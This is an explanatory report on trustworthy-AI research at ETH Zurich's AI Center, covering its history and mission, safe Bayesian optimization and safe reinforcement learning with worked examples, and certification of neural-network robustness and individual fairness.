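# Trustworthy and responsible AI research at the ETH AI Center

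## What the ETH AI Center means by trustworthy AI

The ETH AI Center is the university-wide hub for AI research at ETH Zurich, one of Switzerland's two federal universities. It opened in October 2020, and its members are professors who run research groups in their own departments. It started with a core of 29 professorships from seven departments, in fundamental subjects such as machine learning, machine perception and natural language understanding, according to ELLIS's *New centre for AI research opens at ETH Zurich* (2020). ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, is a research network that the Center planned to join from the outset. Andreas Krause, a professor of computer science who heads ETH's Learning & Adaptive Systems group, became the Center's chair, and Alexander Ilic, an entrepreneur who had until then led Magic Leap Switzerland, became its executive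 director.

Membership soon spread well beyond computer science. After one year 102 professors belonged, almost a fifth of all professorships at ETH, and the hundredth to join was an astrophysicist (Science|Business, 2021). By December 2021 members came from all 16 departments (ETH Zurich Foundation, *Researchers looking into AI*, 2021). Growth has been slower since. In May 2026 the ETH AI Center (2026) reported over 120 professors and more than 1,500 associated doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. Five research groups from the universities of Zurich and St. Gallen also take part. Krause and Ilic were still chair and executive director when ETH News published *A development freeze would jeopardise transparency*, a joint interview about the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. By May 2026 the Center also had a Co-Director, a post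 it had advertised in early 2025.

In the guidelines for its first fellowships, the ETH AI Center (2020) described its goal as "trustworthy, accessible, and inclusive AI systems" that serve society. The same three adjectives appear in ETH Zurich's *ETH AI Center Doctoral Fellowships 2026* (2025). Recruitment notices from 2026 describe the mission more plainly as fostering interdisciplinary AI research and carrying it from science into society. None of these texts defines "trustworthy". The announcement of the center's opening came closer to a definition, stating that AI models should work reliably and that their results should be robust, explainable and fair.

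The Center sorts its work into foundations, applications and implications. One example at its opening was an app that uses four indicators to predict jaundice in newborn babies 48 hours before the first symptoms. The learning method behind such an app belongs to foundations, and its use in a maternity ward belongs to applications. Implications would include how far parents and doctors should rely on it, since hospital stays are getting shorter and symptoms may first appear at home.

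### Krause's account of trustworthiness

At the opening, Krause called reliability and interpretability "essential to AI research" and linked both to the ethics and social impact of the technology. There was also a commercial argument, that people accept reliable systems more readily and that wide acceptance is a competitive advantage. Krause gave a fuller account in *Trustworthy AI requires interdisciplinary collaboration*, an interview, probably from July 2021, by the ETH Board, which oversees the two federal universities. There Krause asked that AI be as reliable and manageable as conventional software. The main obstacle, Krause said, is that nobody can assess an AI system's trustworthiness except in a specific application. Problems in medicine do not translate directly into those of law or insurance, and a bad film recommendation does far less harm than a mistake by a self-driving car.

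If trustworthiness depends on the application, a researcher cannot establish it by studying the algorithm alone. Somebody who knows the hospital or the road has to say which errors matter and how many are tolerable. Ilic likewise argued in the ETH News interview that developers of tests and certificates for AI must design them for specific applications. The argument is most convincing for systems with one task and harder to apply to general-purpose language models, which people use for thousands of tasks that their developers never listed. Krause's interview probably predates the mass use of such models.

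Krause's example of unreliability is an image recognition system in a self-driving car that may read a road sign correctly but fail once someone puts a sticker on it. A human driver would hardly notice the sticker, so the failure is surprising, and Krause wanted learning algorithms to avoid such surprises. The example also shows why average accuracy is a poor measure of reliability. A system could read 99.9% of signs correctly in test images without stickers and still fail on nearly every sign that has one.

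Krause used the same road sign to explain what interpretability should deliver. Krause did not think it mandatory to understand precisely how a machine learning system reaches a decision. People can explain their decisions to others without knowing the neurobiological causes, and Krause wanted algorithms to imitate that ability. For the road sign, a researcher could check whether the model had relied on the background or marginal details instead of the sign's relevant features. Imitating human explanations may not be enough for this check, because people sometimes give sincere explanations that have little to do with why they acted, and a machine that imitated them well could do the same. Finding out whether the answer depended on the background requires evidence about the model's actual computation, or at least an experiment that changes the background and leaves the sign alone.

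Krause said that algorithms that affect people must meet high ethical standards, but that a computer scientist cannot decide alone, and for all cases, what makes a decision fair. Mathematics can show that a lending model approves two groups at equal rates, but whether the aim should be equal approval rates, equal error rates or something else is a question for lawyers, ethicists and the people affected. Privacy also came up in the interview as a European value, alongside reliability, fairness and transparency.

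Alessandro Curioni, head of IBM Research Zurich and a partner of the Center, gave a somewhat different list for the ETH Zurich Foundation: fairness, transparency, explainability and privacy. Curioni mentioned robustness against attack only when explaining these four, whereas Krause put reliability first. Krause's order fits his research, much of which concerns machines that must learn without causing damage.

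### How far the Center sets a research agenda

The fellowship calls outline what the Center wants researched. In 2020, the ETH AI Center invited applications on subjects including interpretability and explainability; safety, reliability and robustness; fairness and bias; and privacy-preserving systems. By October 2025, ETH Zurich had added "Trustworthy AI Systems", foundation models and AI agents to the list, kept safety, reliability and robustness, and paired privacy with security. Interpretability and fairness no longer had separate entries, but the list was explicitly open-ended, and "Trustworthy AI Systems" may well cover them.

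These are lists of interests, without goals, milestones or an order of priority. Any account of the Center's agenda must therefore be inferred from its mission, lists like these and the papers of affiliated groups. Professors choose their own research questions, as is usual at a university, and members work in fields as varied as astrophysics, architecture and medicine, so they are unlikely to share a single research programme.

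The Center can influence research at the margin, most directly through its fellowships. Private donors and a foundation, the Heidi Ras Stiftung, paid for the first fellowships. The first 25 fellows, 17 doctoral students and eight postdoctoral researchers, started in 2021. Doctoral fellows propose their own project and work with two supervisors of equal standing from different fields. In 2020 the selection criteria included whether a candidate's research area complied with the Center's vision. ETH Zurich Foundation's *Uplift* describes one fellow, Riccardo De Santi, who works on AI for scientific discovery across three laboratories, under Krause, Niao He and Kjell Jorner. Another fellow, with supervisors in two laboratories, needed time to adapt to their different research cultures and came to see the difference as an advantage.

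The doctoral fellowship program is small, however. The 2025 call offered five to eight positions, and a fellowship lasts three years with a possible fourth. At that rate the Center would have at most about thirty doctoral fellows at a time, among more than 1,500 associated young researchers.

Industry has some influence too. IBM Research supports several topics in the 2025 call, including AI for quantum computing, agents for data integration and very compact vision-language models. None of the IBM topics falls under trustworthy systems, security and privacy, or safety. The Center also incubates start-ups and holds public events. More than 900 people from research and industry discussed applications of AI at its AI+X Summit in October 2021. According to the ETH AI Center's job notice *Academic Programs Lead*, staff manage an exchange with Stanford and help professors write large grant proposals.

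Computing time probably gives the Center more influence than any of these. The Center and its counterpart at EPFL, the federal university in Lausanne, form the Swiss National AI Institute. The Institute's first project, the Swiss AI Initiative, started in December 2023 with 20 million Swiss francs and over 10 million hours of processor time on Alps, a Swiss supercomputer with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips. A steering committee sets the project's direction and allocates its resources. Krause, Ana Klimovic and Siddhartha Mishra vote for the ETH AI Center, and three professors vote for EPFL, as the Swiss AI Initiative's *Organization* shows. Few university groups could pay for that much computing, so the committee decides which large experiments happen. The calls for proposals cover open foundation models and applications of importance to society. Krause and Ilic consider openness part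 of trustworthiness because outsiders can examine the data behind an open model for bias and flaws.

### From a requirement to a guarantee

Krause's view that every application brings its own requirements has a counterpart in mathematics, the *specification*, which states precisely what a system must or must not do. For the road sign, a specification might require the system to still recognise a stop sign when a sticker covers up to 5% of its surface. Choosing that limit is the part of the work that requires knowledge of roads. A proof that the system meets this specification does not show that it will recognise the sign when a sticker covers 6% of it, or in snow.

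Many of the systems that Krause's group studies learn by *reinforcement learning*. The program chooses an action, receives a number called a reward, and over many attempts gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. A robot arm rewarded for placing parts quickly will try fast movements, and some will overshoot the target, because the program learns what a movement does by trying it. If an overshoot of more than 5 millimetres damages the machine, the specification "never overshoot by more than 5 millimetres" has to hold from the first attempt onwards.

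The engineer therefore wants to know whether a speed is safe before the arm tries it. A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model suited to this. It predicts the value of an unknown function at every input and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, which is small near existing measurements and grows with distance from them.

Suppose the arm has ten speed settings, from 1 to 10. The safety margin is 5 millimetres minus the overshoot, so the specification requires a margin of at least zero. The engineer tests setting 3, which long use has shown to be harmless, and measures an overshoot of 1 millimetre, which leaves a margin of 4 millimetres. Before this test, the margin at every setting had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 millimetres in the model. Margins at two settings a distance *d* apart had a correlation of *r* = exp(−*d*²/8), so nearby settings tended to have similar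 margins. If the measurement is exact, the predicted margin at distance *d* from setting 3 is now 4*r* millimetres, with a standard deviation of 2√(1 − *r*²) millimetres.

The engineer then has to decide how much doubt to tolerate. A *high-probability guarantee* is a theorem that a stated property holds with probability at least 1 − δ, provided its assumptions are true. If δ is 0.05 and the property is that the true margin lies above a calculated lower confidence bound at all ten settings, each setting can have an error probability of 0.5%, because the chance of an error at any of the ten is then at most 5%. A normally distributed quantity falls more than 2.58 standard deviations below its mean 0.5% of the time, so the bound is the prediction minus 2.58 standard deviations.

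| Speed setting | Predicted margin (mm) | Standard deviation (mm) | Lower bound (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (measured) | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 3.53 | 0.94 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 2.43 | 1.59 | −1.68 |
| 6 | 1.30 | 1.89 | −3.58 |

Setting 4 passes because its lower bound is above zero. Setting 5 does not pass, although the best guess is that it has more than 2 millimetres to spare. Testing setting 4 will narrow the uncertainty around it and may raise setting 5's lower bound enough for that setting to pass too. Krause's safe Bayesian optimization builds on this calculation to search for good settings while testing only those that the model classifies as safe. A guarantee over a whole series of tests needs wider bounds, since each new measurement produces a new set of bounds and a new chance of error.

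The correlation formula was an assumption, and the single measurement cannot confirm it. Suppose the margin varies twice as fast between settings, so the correct correlation is exp(−*d*²/2). Setting 4 then has the prediction and uncertainty that the table gives for setting 5, with a lower bound of −1.68. The engineer who trusted the first formula put the chance that setting 4 would damage the arm at about 1 in 11,000, but under the correct formula it is about 6%.

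## Learning by trial without crossing a safety limit

The engineer in the robot-arm example tested one speed setting and could then certify one more. In 2015, Yanan Sui, Alkis Gotovos, Joel Burdick and Andreas Krause published SafeOpt, a safe Bayesian optimization algorithm that repeats this step.

### SafeOpt

The user supplies a threshold and at least one setting known to be safe. The function being explored might be a controller's performance, which must never drop below a minimum, or a patient's comfort under different treatment settings. In the original version, one function measures both quality and safety, but later versions allow separate safety functions.

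SafeOpt starts each round by fitting a Gaussian process to all the noisy measurements so far. For every setting, it computes a lower and an upper bound, β standard deviations below and above the model's prediction. It then enlarges the safe set, which the 2015 version does using a Lipschitz constant *L*, a limit on how fast the function can change. If a safe setting has lower bound ℓ, another setting at distance *d* joins the safe set when ℓ − *Ld* is at or above the threshold.

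SafeOpt considers two kinds of safe setting for its next test. The first kind could be the best setting, because its upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set. The second kind could enlarge the safe set, because a good result there would show that a setting still outside it is safe. SafeOpt tests whichever of these settings has the widest gap between its bounds, then begins the next round.

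A variant popular in robotics drops the Lipschitz constant and allows any setting whose own lower bound is above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0, the predicted value 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.2. With β = 2, the lower bound is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so the algorithm may try the setting. Raising β to 3 with the same data lowers the bound to −0.1, which rules the setting out.

If β is large enough and the other assumptions hold, SafeOpt will, with high probability, never test an unsafe setting. It also converges to the best setting it can reach through safe steps, so it will not find a better one that lies beyond a stretch of unsafe settings.

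In 2016, Felix Berkenkamp, Angela Schoellig and Krause used the variant without a Lipschitz constant to tune the flight controller for quadrotors, small drones with four rotors. They fixed β at 2. SafeOpt compares settings on a grid, which is impractical for a machine with many controls because ten values for each of ten controls already make ten billion combinations. In 2019, Johannes Kirschner and colleagues tuned a particle accelerator with a method that used random projections to make the search manageable. Other groups have applied SafeOpt or its variants to deep brain stimulation and robot learning.

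### The smoothness bound

These applications show that the method is useful, but not that its guarantee held. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation they knew of, including those for the quadrotor and the accelerator, replaced the theoretically valid β with a rule of thumb. Different groups set β to 2, 3 or 4.

A valid choice is

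β = *B* + (*R*/√λ) · √(2 ln(det(*I* + *K*/λ)/δ)).

The second term is easy to compute. *R* limits the size of the measurement noise, λ is the noise variance that the model assumes, *K* is the matrix of correlations between the tested settings, and δ is the permitted probability of error. *B* is harder to determine. It is an upper limit on the unknown function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which measures how strongly the function bends and swings relative to the correlation formula in the Gaussian process.

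In the robot arm model, a safety margin of 4 millimetres at both setting 3 and setting 4 is compatible with a norm of 2.1, while a margin that falls from 4 to −4 millimetres between the two settings requires a norm of at least 8.3. An engineer who enters *B* = 5 therefore rules out such a fall before taking any measurements.

Engineers have no reliable way to choose *B*, the upper bound on the function's norm that SafeOpt requires. Many formulas for the norm exist, but they require exact values of the function, and in numerical work they give lower bounds, while safety requires an upper bound. Engineers also cannot adjust *B* after a few failures, because SafeOpt is meant for cases where even one failure is unacceptable. If they choose a very large *B*, SafeOpt's confidence bounds may become so wide that it cannot certify anything new as safe.

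Fiedler and colleagues tested what happens when β is wrong. They generated 100 random functions with norm 10, drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each and computed bounds with β = 2. On average the true function crossed its bounds in 2,727 of the 10,000 cases. The standard deviation was 3,882, so the rate differed enormously between functions. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function generated in the same way, with these results:

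| Choice of β | Runs with a safety violation, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Calculated with a norm of 2.5, which is too low | 1,338 |
| Calculated with the true norm | 0 |

The calculated versions used δ = 0.01, which permits about 100 failures. The failure rates probably do not carry over to a drone, because the threshold lay just below the function's average value, leaving many unsafe settings that the algorithm could try. But they show that the theorem's guarantee holds when its assumption is true and can fail badly when the norm is wrong. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, a shorter paper for control engineers, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) concluded that nobody can currently ensure the practical safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms that rely on such a bound.

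Their alternative, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to test, but not to determine which settings are safe. The user supplies a Lipschitz constant *L*, which bounds the slope, and a limit *E* on the measurement error. After measuring a value *y*, LoSBO certifies a setting at distance *d* as safe if *y* − *E* − *Ld* is at or above the safety threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0, the measurement is 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 and the slope is at most 0.2 per unit. The true value is then at least 0.4 and can't fall below 0 within two units, so every setting within that distance is safe.

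This guarantee holds with certainty if *L* and *E* are correct, and users can change β without affecting safety. In exchange, LoSBO loses SafeOpt's proof that the search will find the best reachable setting. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO explores poorly in some pathological cases, although none appeared in their experiments.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, reply that the noise limit and the Lipschitz constant are also unknown, and that estimating the Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating the norm. This is fair if the constant has to be estimated from data, and Fiedler and colleagues themselves warn that such an estimate would need measurements that must already be safe. But a Lipschitz constant has a physical meaning. An engineer may know from physics or a good simulator that one more unit of gain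 cannot change the error by more than a certain amount, whereas nobody has comparable intuitions about an RKHS norm.

That advantage shrinks near the edge of stability, where safety matters most. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system whose distance from its resting point is multiplied by *a* at every step. With *a* = 0.9999 the distance shrinks toward zero, and with *a* = 1.0001 it grows without limit. Because such a tiny change in *a* makes a large difference in the result, both the norm and the Lipschitz constant are large there, and a correct value for the Lipschitz constant would force LoSBO to take very small steps.

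Tokmak and colleagues prefer to estimate the norm as the data come in. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far, discards a limited number of those with the largest norms and uses the largest remaining norm as *B*. A neural network supplies a second estimate, which can only make the result more cautious. With the paper's settings, *B* is high enough with probability at least 90%, and this holds with 99% confidence. With δ = 0.01, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, which is low for a machine that must never fail.

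In practice the estimate did better than that, and was too low for only two of 200 test functions. The algorithm also tuned two parameters of a controller that balances a real pendulum, and all 30 rounds were safe. The proof, however, assumes that the unknown function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues concede that this is a prior belief about the unknown function. Their 200 test functions were random sums of much the same kind as those used for the estimate, so the test gives little evidence about what happens when that belief is wrong. The method replaces an unknown number with an assumed distribution that nobody can check, though it lets the data correct a bad first guess.

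### SOOPER and the cost budget

SafeOpt treats each trial as a single choice of settings with a single result. A car that is learning to drive makes many choices per second, and each one changes the situation in which it makes the next. The usual description of such a problem is a *constrained Markov decision process*. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to another, and a reward and a cost for every step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the aim is to find the policy that maximizes

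E[Σ γᵗ *r*ₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ *c*ₜ] ≤ *d*.

Here *r*ₜ and *c*ₜ are the reward and cost at step *t*, E is the average over chance events, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The budget *d* limits the total cost. Because cost has its own budget, a policy cannot make up for a collision by reaching the goal sooner, which prevents one form of reward hacking. Safe exploration also requires every policy tried during learning to stay within the budget.

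*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm for this problem. The paper comes from ETH Zurich, with Krause as the last author, and the ETH AI Center partly funded it. SOOPER starts with a cautious policy that is safe but performs poorly, which engineers might obtain from a simulator or old driving data. It also learns a model of how the world responds to actions, with an uncertainty for each prediction, and uses this model to train a more ambitious policy.

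Before each step, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic prediction of the cost of taking the ambitious policy's next action and then following the cautious policy to the end. The prediction is pessimistic because it includes a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. If the sum is below the budget, SOOPER takes the action. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over.

In an example with a budget of 10 and no discounting, the cost so far is 6 and the predicted cost is 3. The sum is 9, so the ambitious policy continues. That step costs 1, which brings the cost so far to 7, and the next proposed action has a predicted cost of 3.5. The sum is now 10.5, which exceeds the budget, so the cautious policy takes over. It can still finish within the budget on average because the previous check already included the cost of following it from this point.

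The ambitious policy trains in simulated episodes that stop wherever the fallback would step in. It then receives a low estimate of the reward that the cautious policy would still have earned, so it learns to avoid triggering the fallback whenever it can safely earn more reward. A bonus for visiting uncertain situations keeps the model improving. In tests without these early stops, the policy kept triggering the fallback and incurred high costs.

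Theorem 1 of the paper states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected total cost stays within the budget in every episode. It assumes that:

- random disturbances follow a normal distribution;
- the dynamics, reward and cost have known Lipschitz constants;
- the dynamics have an RKHS norm below a known limit;
- the true dynamics lie within the model's uncertainty bounds throughout learning;
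- the cautious policy is safe under every model that is plausible at the start.

SafeOpt needs a similar norm limit, which Fiedler and colleagues consider unknowable, and SOOPER's limit has to cover the physics of a whole vehicle. The cautious policy matters just as much because it is SOOPER's only fallback. The theorem does not apply on icy roads if the simulator used to produce that policy didn't model ice.

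Even when all its assumptions are true, the theorem only limits average damage, so it does not rule out every individual harm. With a budget of 10, a policy could cause no damage in nine episodes out of ten and damage of 100 in the tenth, and its expected damage would still be 10. The 1 − δ is the probability that this average stays within the budget, so it does not rule out such an episode either. An average may be a sensible measure for minor scrapes, but it is not for injuries unless an injury counts as so much damage that even a small chance of one would exceed the budget. Wendl and colleagues name guarantees for particular dangerous states as an open problem.

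In the experiments, Wendl and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. They found this reliable in practice but did not prove that the true dynamics stayed within the resulting bounds. They first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a race car, using cautious policies trained in simulators with deliberately wrong physics. They estimated costs by averaging over 128 runs and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five tasks, and its reward matched or beat that of every competing method that also did so.

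Two further tests made the tasks harder. One added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1. The theorem doesn't cover this kind of noise, but SOOPER still stayed within its budget. The other halved the size of the target that a simulated robot had to reach, from 0.3 to 0.15. SOOPER succeeded when it started from the policy for the larger target, but versions that learned from scratch failed to converge within 200 episodes, so the prior policy evidently helps with learning as well as safety.

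The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cost was the car's kinetic energy when it hit a tyre, plus a penalty for leaving the arena. Across five seeds, the final policy earned about twice the reward of the simulator-trained prior policy, and the measured cost stayed within the budget throughout. In a second version, the prior policy was learned from 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes of real driving, and SOOPER again improved on it within the budget.

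### One policy, many possible worlds

SOOPER accounts for uncertainty by adding a penalty to the predicted cost, which can make it more cautious than necessary. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, May 2026) presents SBSRL, an algorithm that instead samples several complete models of the world, all plausible given the available data, and accepts a policy only if its expected cost is within the budget in each. If the budget is 10 and a policy costs 7, 8 and 11 in three sampled models, SBSRL rejects it, even though the average is below 9. The full version sets the limit slightly below the budget, because even the best sampled model will not match reality exactly.

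SBSRL also explores without a bonus. It instead requires each new policy to visit situations uncertain enough for the model to learn from. The requirement changes nothing if the policy with the highest predicted reward already does this. Learning ends once no safe policy can meet the requirement. Vignola and colleagues prove that this happens after a finite number of episodes and that the final policy is close to the best one reachable through safe changes. The guarantee again concerns expected cost, and they state that an individual run may exceed the budget.

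On two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, SBSRL with Gaussian processes stayed within the budget in every training episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked only the average prediction exceeded the budget on both tasks. On five harder simulated tasks with neural networks, SBSRL stayed safe in all 25 runs of each task and earned more reward than SOOPER.

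Vignola and colleagues also repeated the race-car test with three seeds, running 75 episodes for each. They set the cost budget at 15 so that the car could touch the tyres lightly. SBSRL improved on its starting policy and stayed within the budget, while the version that used the average prediction had higher costs.

The safety proof requires enough samples for at least one to lie close to the true dynamics. For *n* state variables, a norm limit *B* and a permitted error probability δ, the required number is

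*M* ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−*n*(*B*²/2 + φ))),

where φ grows as the required match becomes closer. With *n* = 4, *B* = 3 and δ = 0.05, the formula calls for nearly 200 million samples even if φ is set to zero. The experiments used 30 with Gaussian processes and five with neural networks. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large and report that far fewer samples were enough in practice. For a smaller *B* the requirement falls steeply, but a smaller *B* is also a stronger claim about a system that nobody fully knows.

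The main pendulum and cart experiments also departed from the proof by drawing fresh randomness at every time step instead of following one sampled model through a whole run. In a separate comparison with 30 samples, this shortcut and the method covered by the theory both stayed within the budget, while a third method, which drew new models after each episode, slightly exceeded it on the cart task. The neural-network version that drove the car is, in the authors' words, "only provided as an empirical heuristic", so the test runs are the only evidence that it is safe.

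## Proving robustness and fairness, and measuring privacy

The proofs for SafeOpt and SOOPER depend on assumptions about a machine whose behaviour nobody fully knows. A trained neural network that classifies images or loan applications is easier to reason about in one respect, because anyone who has its weights can calculate its output for any input. A proof about such a network needs no assumptions about noise or smoothness. It still needs a specification, which is the hardest part of proving fairness.

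Much of ETH's work on these proofs comes from the group of Martin Vechev, a professor of computer science. ETH Zurich (2021) named Vechev and Krause as researchers of trustworthy AI at the Center.

ETH Zurich's course on reliable and trustworthy AI shows how researchers group the problems. In 2023 and 2024, the course had parts on robustness, privacy and fairness, and a fourth that applied all three to large general-purpose models. The 2025 course kept robustness and privacy but replaced the other two parts with one on provenance and evaluation, which covers watermarks for AI-generated content, benchmark quality and the link between the EU AI Act and technical tests. None of the 2025 lecture titles mentions fairness, which had two lectures in 2024.

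### Certifying that an answer cannot flip

*Robustness certification* is a proof that a network's answer stays the same for every input within a stated range. Testing cannot replace it because there can be too many inputs to try. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels, so even if each could take only two values, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) presented DeepPoly, a program from Vechev's group that handles the whole range in one calculation.

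Suppose a network has two inputs, *x*₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and *x*₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. Its margin, the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one, is

ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂).

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The simplest method tracks a separate interval for each term. The first term lies between 0.5 and 0.9 and the second between 0.1 and 0.5, so the margin is at least 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. A margin of zero is a tie, so this bound does not prove that the margin is positive. The bound is too low because it uses *x*₁ = 0.4 in the first term and *x*₁ = 0.6 in the second, although *x*₁ must have the same value in both.

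DeepPoly avoids this by storing two linear formulas for each neuron, in addition to a lowest and a highest value. The formulas bound the neuron in terms of earlier ones. To bound the margin, DeepPoly substitutes these formulas backwards until only the inputs remain. In the example, both ReLU inputs are always positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and the margin becomes (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂. This is at least 0.2, so the answer cannot flip.

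The calculation loses precision when the input to a ReLU can be either negative or positive. DeepPoly then encloses the bent function between two straight lines. If the input *z* runs from *l* to *u*, the upper line is *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*). The lower line is either 0 or *z*, whichever encloses the smaller area. Widening the range of *x*₁ in the example has this effect on the second ReLU:

| Range of *x*₁ | Lower bound from separate intervals | Lower bound from DeepPoly | True smallest margin |
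|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.133 | 0.2 |
| 0 to 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.025 | 0.1 |

With the widest range the answer still never flips, but DeepPoly cannot prove it, so a failed proof is not evidence of a fault in the network. Splitting the range can help. If DeepPoly analyses *x*₁ from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.3 to 0.6 separately, the lower bounds are 0.02 and 0.2, and the two proofs together cover the full range. Singh and colleagues certified images against rotation in the same way, by dividing the range of angles into small pieces. Splitting works well for one angle, but dividing the range of every pixel would again leave 2⁷⁸⁴ cases to check.

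A successful proof, by contrast, is certain. It even allows for the rounding errors of computer arithmetic, which some earlier tools ignored.

Singh and colleagues took the first 100 test images from each of two standard collections and kept those that the network classified correctly. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a permitted change of 0.01 per pixel, DeepPoly certified 69% of the images for a network of 1,810 hidden neurons, compared with 46% for an earlier method, DeepZ. Networks trained to make certification easier reached much higher rates. One with 34,688 hidden neurons reached 97% for changes of up to 0.1 and 43% for changes of up to 0.3.

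Small colour photographs were harder to certify. For a purpose-trained network with 62,464 hidden neurons, DeepPoly certified 52% of the correctly classified images against changes of 0.006 per pixel, about one and a half steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. It certified 40% against changes of 0.008. A person would hardly notice changes of either size.

These specifications also don't cover the sticker on Krause's road sign. Singh and colleagues let every pixel change by a small amount, but a sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount, so a network certified for small changes may still misread the sign. An engineer could write a specification for stickers, but the bounds become looser as it covers more sizes, colours and positions.

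DeepPoly is still taught at ETH, and *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as one of the most widely used certifiers of its type. But it does not work for large language models, partly because of their size. The largest network in the 2019 tests had 88,500 hidden neurons in six layers, while language models have billions of weights and many more layers. Each straight-line enclosure adds some slack, which later layers amplify. According to *SoK* (2020), a survey of the field, methods of this kind could not certify any useful robustness for networks of more than about ten layers.

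Tighter enclosures exist, but *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) explains that enclosing one neuron at a time limits what they can achieve. Methods that enclose several neurons together overcome this limit but require more computation.

Even with unlimited computing power, robustness would be hard to prove for language models, because it is unclear what counts as a small change to a sentence. In an image, each pixel is a number, so small changes are easy to define. But replacing one word in a sentence can reverse its meaning, while a complete rewording can preserve it. A model can also phrase a good answer in countless ways, so there is no single label that must stay the same. ETH's 2025 course covers language models in a lecture on attacks and defences. Such defences may still fail against a new attack, even if they have survived every known one.

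### Similar people, similar outcomes

A lender might want to prove that an applicant's race cannot change its decision. This problem has the same form as the image problem, with race in place of the pixel values. *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020), also from Vechev's group, presents LCIFR, a method for such proofs.

They certify *individual fairness*, the requirement that similar people receive similar outcomes. Statistical definitions of fairness instead compare groups, for example by requiring equal approval rates. A lender can satisfy such a definition and still treat particular applicants arbitrarily. Individual fairness rules this out for any two people who count as similar.

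LCIFR divides the work among three parties. A regulator writes a rule φ(*x*, *x*′) that decides whether two people *x* and *x*′ are similar. One such rule requires all categories except race to match and every number, such as income, to differ by no more than a set amount. A data producer then trains a network called an encoder, which turns each person's record into a list of numbers and places similar people close together. A data consumer, such as the lender, trains a classifier on those numbers. The model *M*, made up of the encoder and the classifier, is fair to person *x* if

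*M*(*x*′) = *M*(*x*) for every *x*′ with φ(*x*, *x*′) = 1.

The proof has two steps. The producer calculates the largest distance, in any one coordinate, between the person's encoded position and that of anyone similar. The consumer then proves that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere within that distance. Suppose the encoding has two coordinates, the distance is 0.1, and the classifier approves an applicant when a score with weights 2 and −1 is above zero. Changing each coordinate by up to 0.1 can lower the score by at most 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. An applicant with a score of 0.5 therefore gets a certificate, because everyone similar scores at least 0.2. With a distance of 0.2, the score could drop by 0.6, so the proof would fail.

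The consumer does not need to know the similarity rule or see the original record. A company could therefore demand certificates from several teams that use the same data, including teams with no interest in fairness.

Ruoss and colleagues tested the method on public datasets about income, credit, crime, health and law school. They compared it with the same kind of model trained without the fairness requirement. Under a rule that ignored differences in certain categories and small differences in numbers, the results included:

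| Dataset | Certified without LCIFR | Certified with LCIFR | Accuracy without LCIFR | Accuracy with LCIFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 24.7% | 97.3% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| Adult (income) | 47.5% | 97.6% | 83.3% | 81.3% |
| German (credit) | 68.0% | 95.5% | 76.0% | 70.0% |
| Law School | 11.6% | 28.9% | 84.4% | 84.5% |

Enforcing fairness did not reduce accuracy on the health data but lowered it by six percentage points on the German credit data. The figure for Law School is low because the setting used there enforced the requirement only weakly. Certification took about a second or less per person on average, but the networks were tiny. The encoder had at most one hidden layer of 20 neurons, which may be enough for a table of applicants but not for photographs or free text.

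The strength of the certificate depends on the similarity rule. Suppose the rule ignores race but requires postcodes to match. In a segregated city, two applicants with equal incomes and different races will often have different postcodes, so they do not count as similar. The lender can then reject one and approve the other, and both can still have valid certificates. Dropping the postcode requirement would fix this case, but somebody would have to decide that postcodes are irrelevant to credit, and a lender might disagree. This is the kind of choice Krause meant when he said that computer scientists cannot settle fairness alone.

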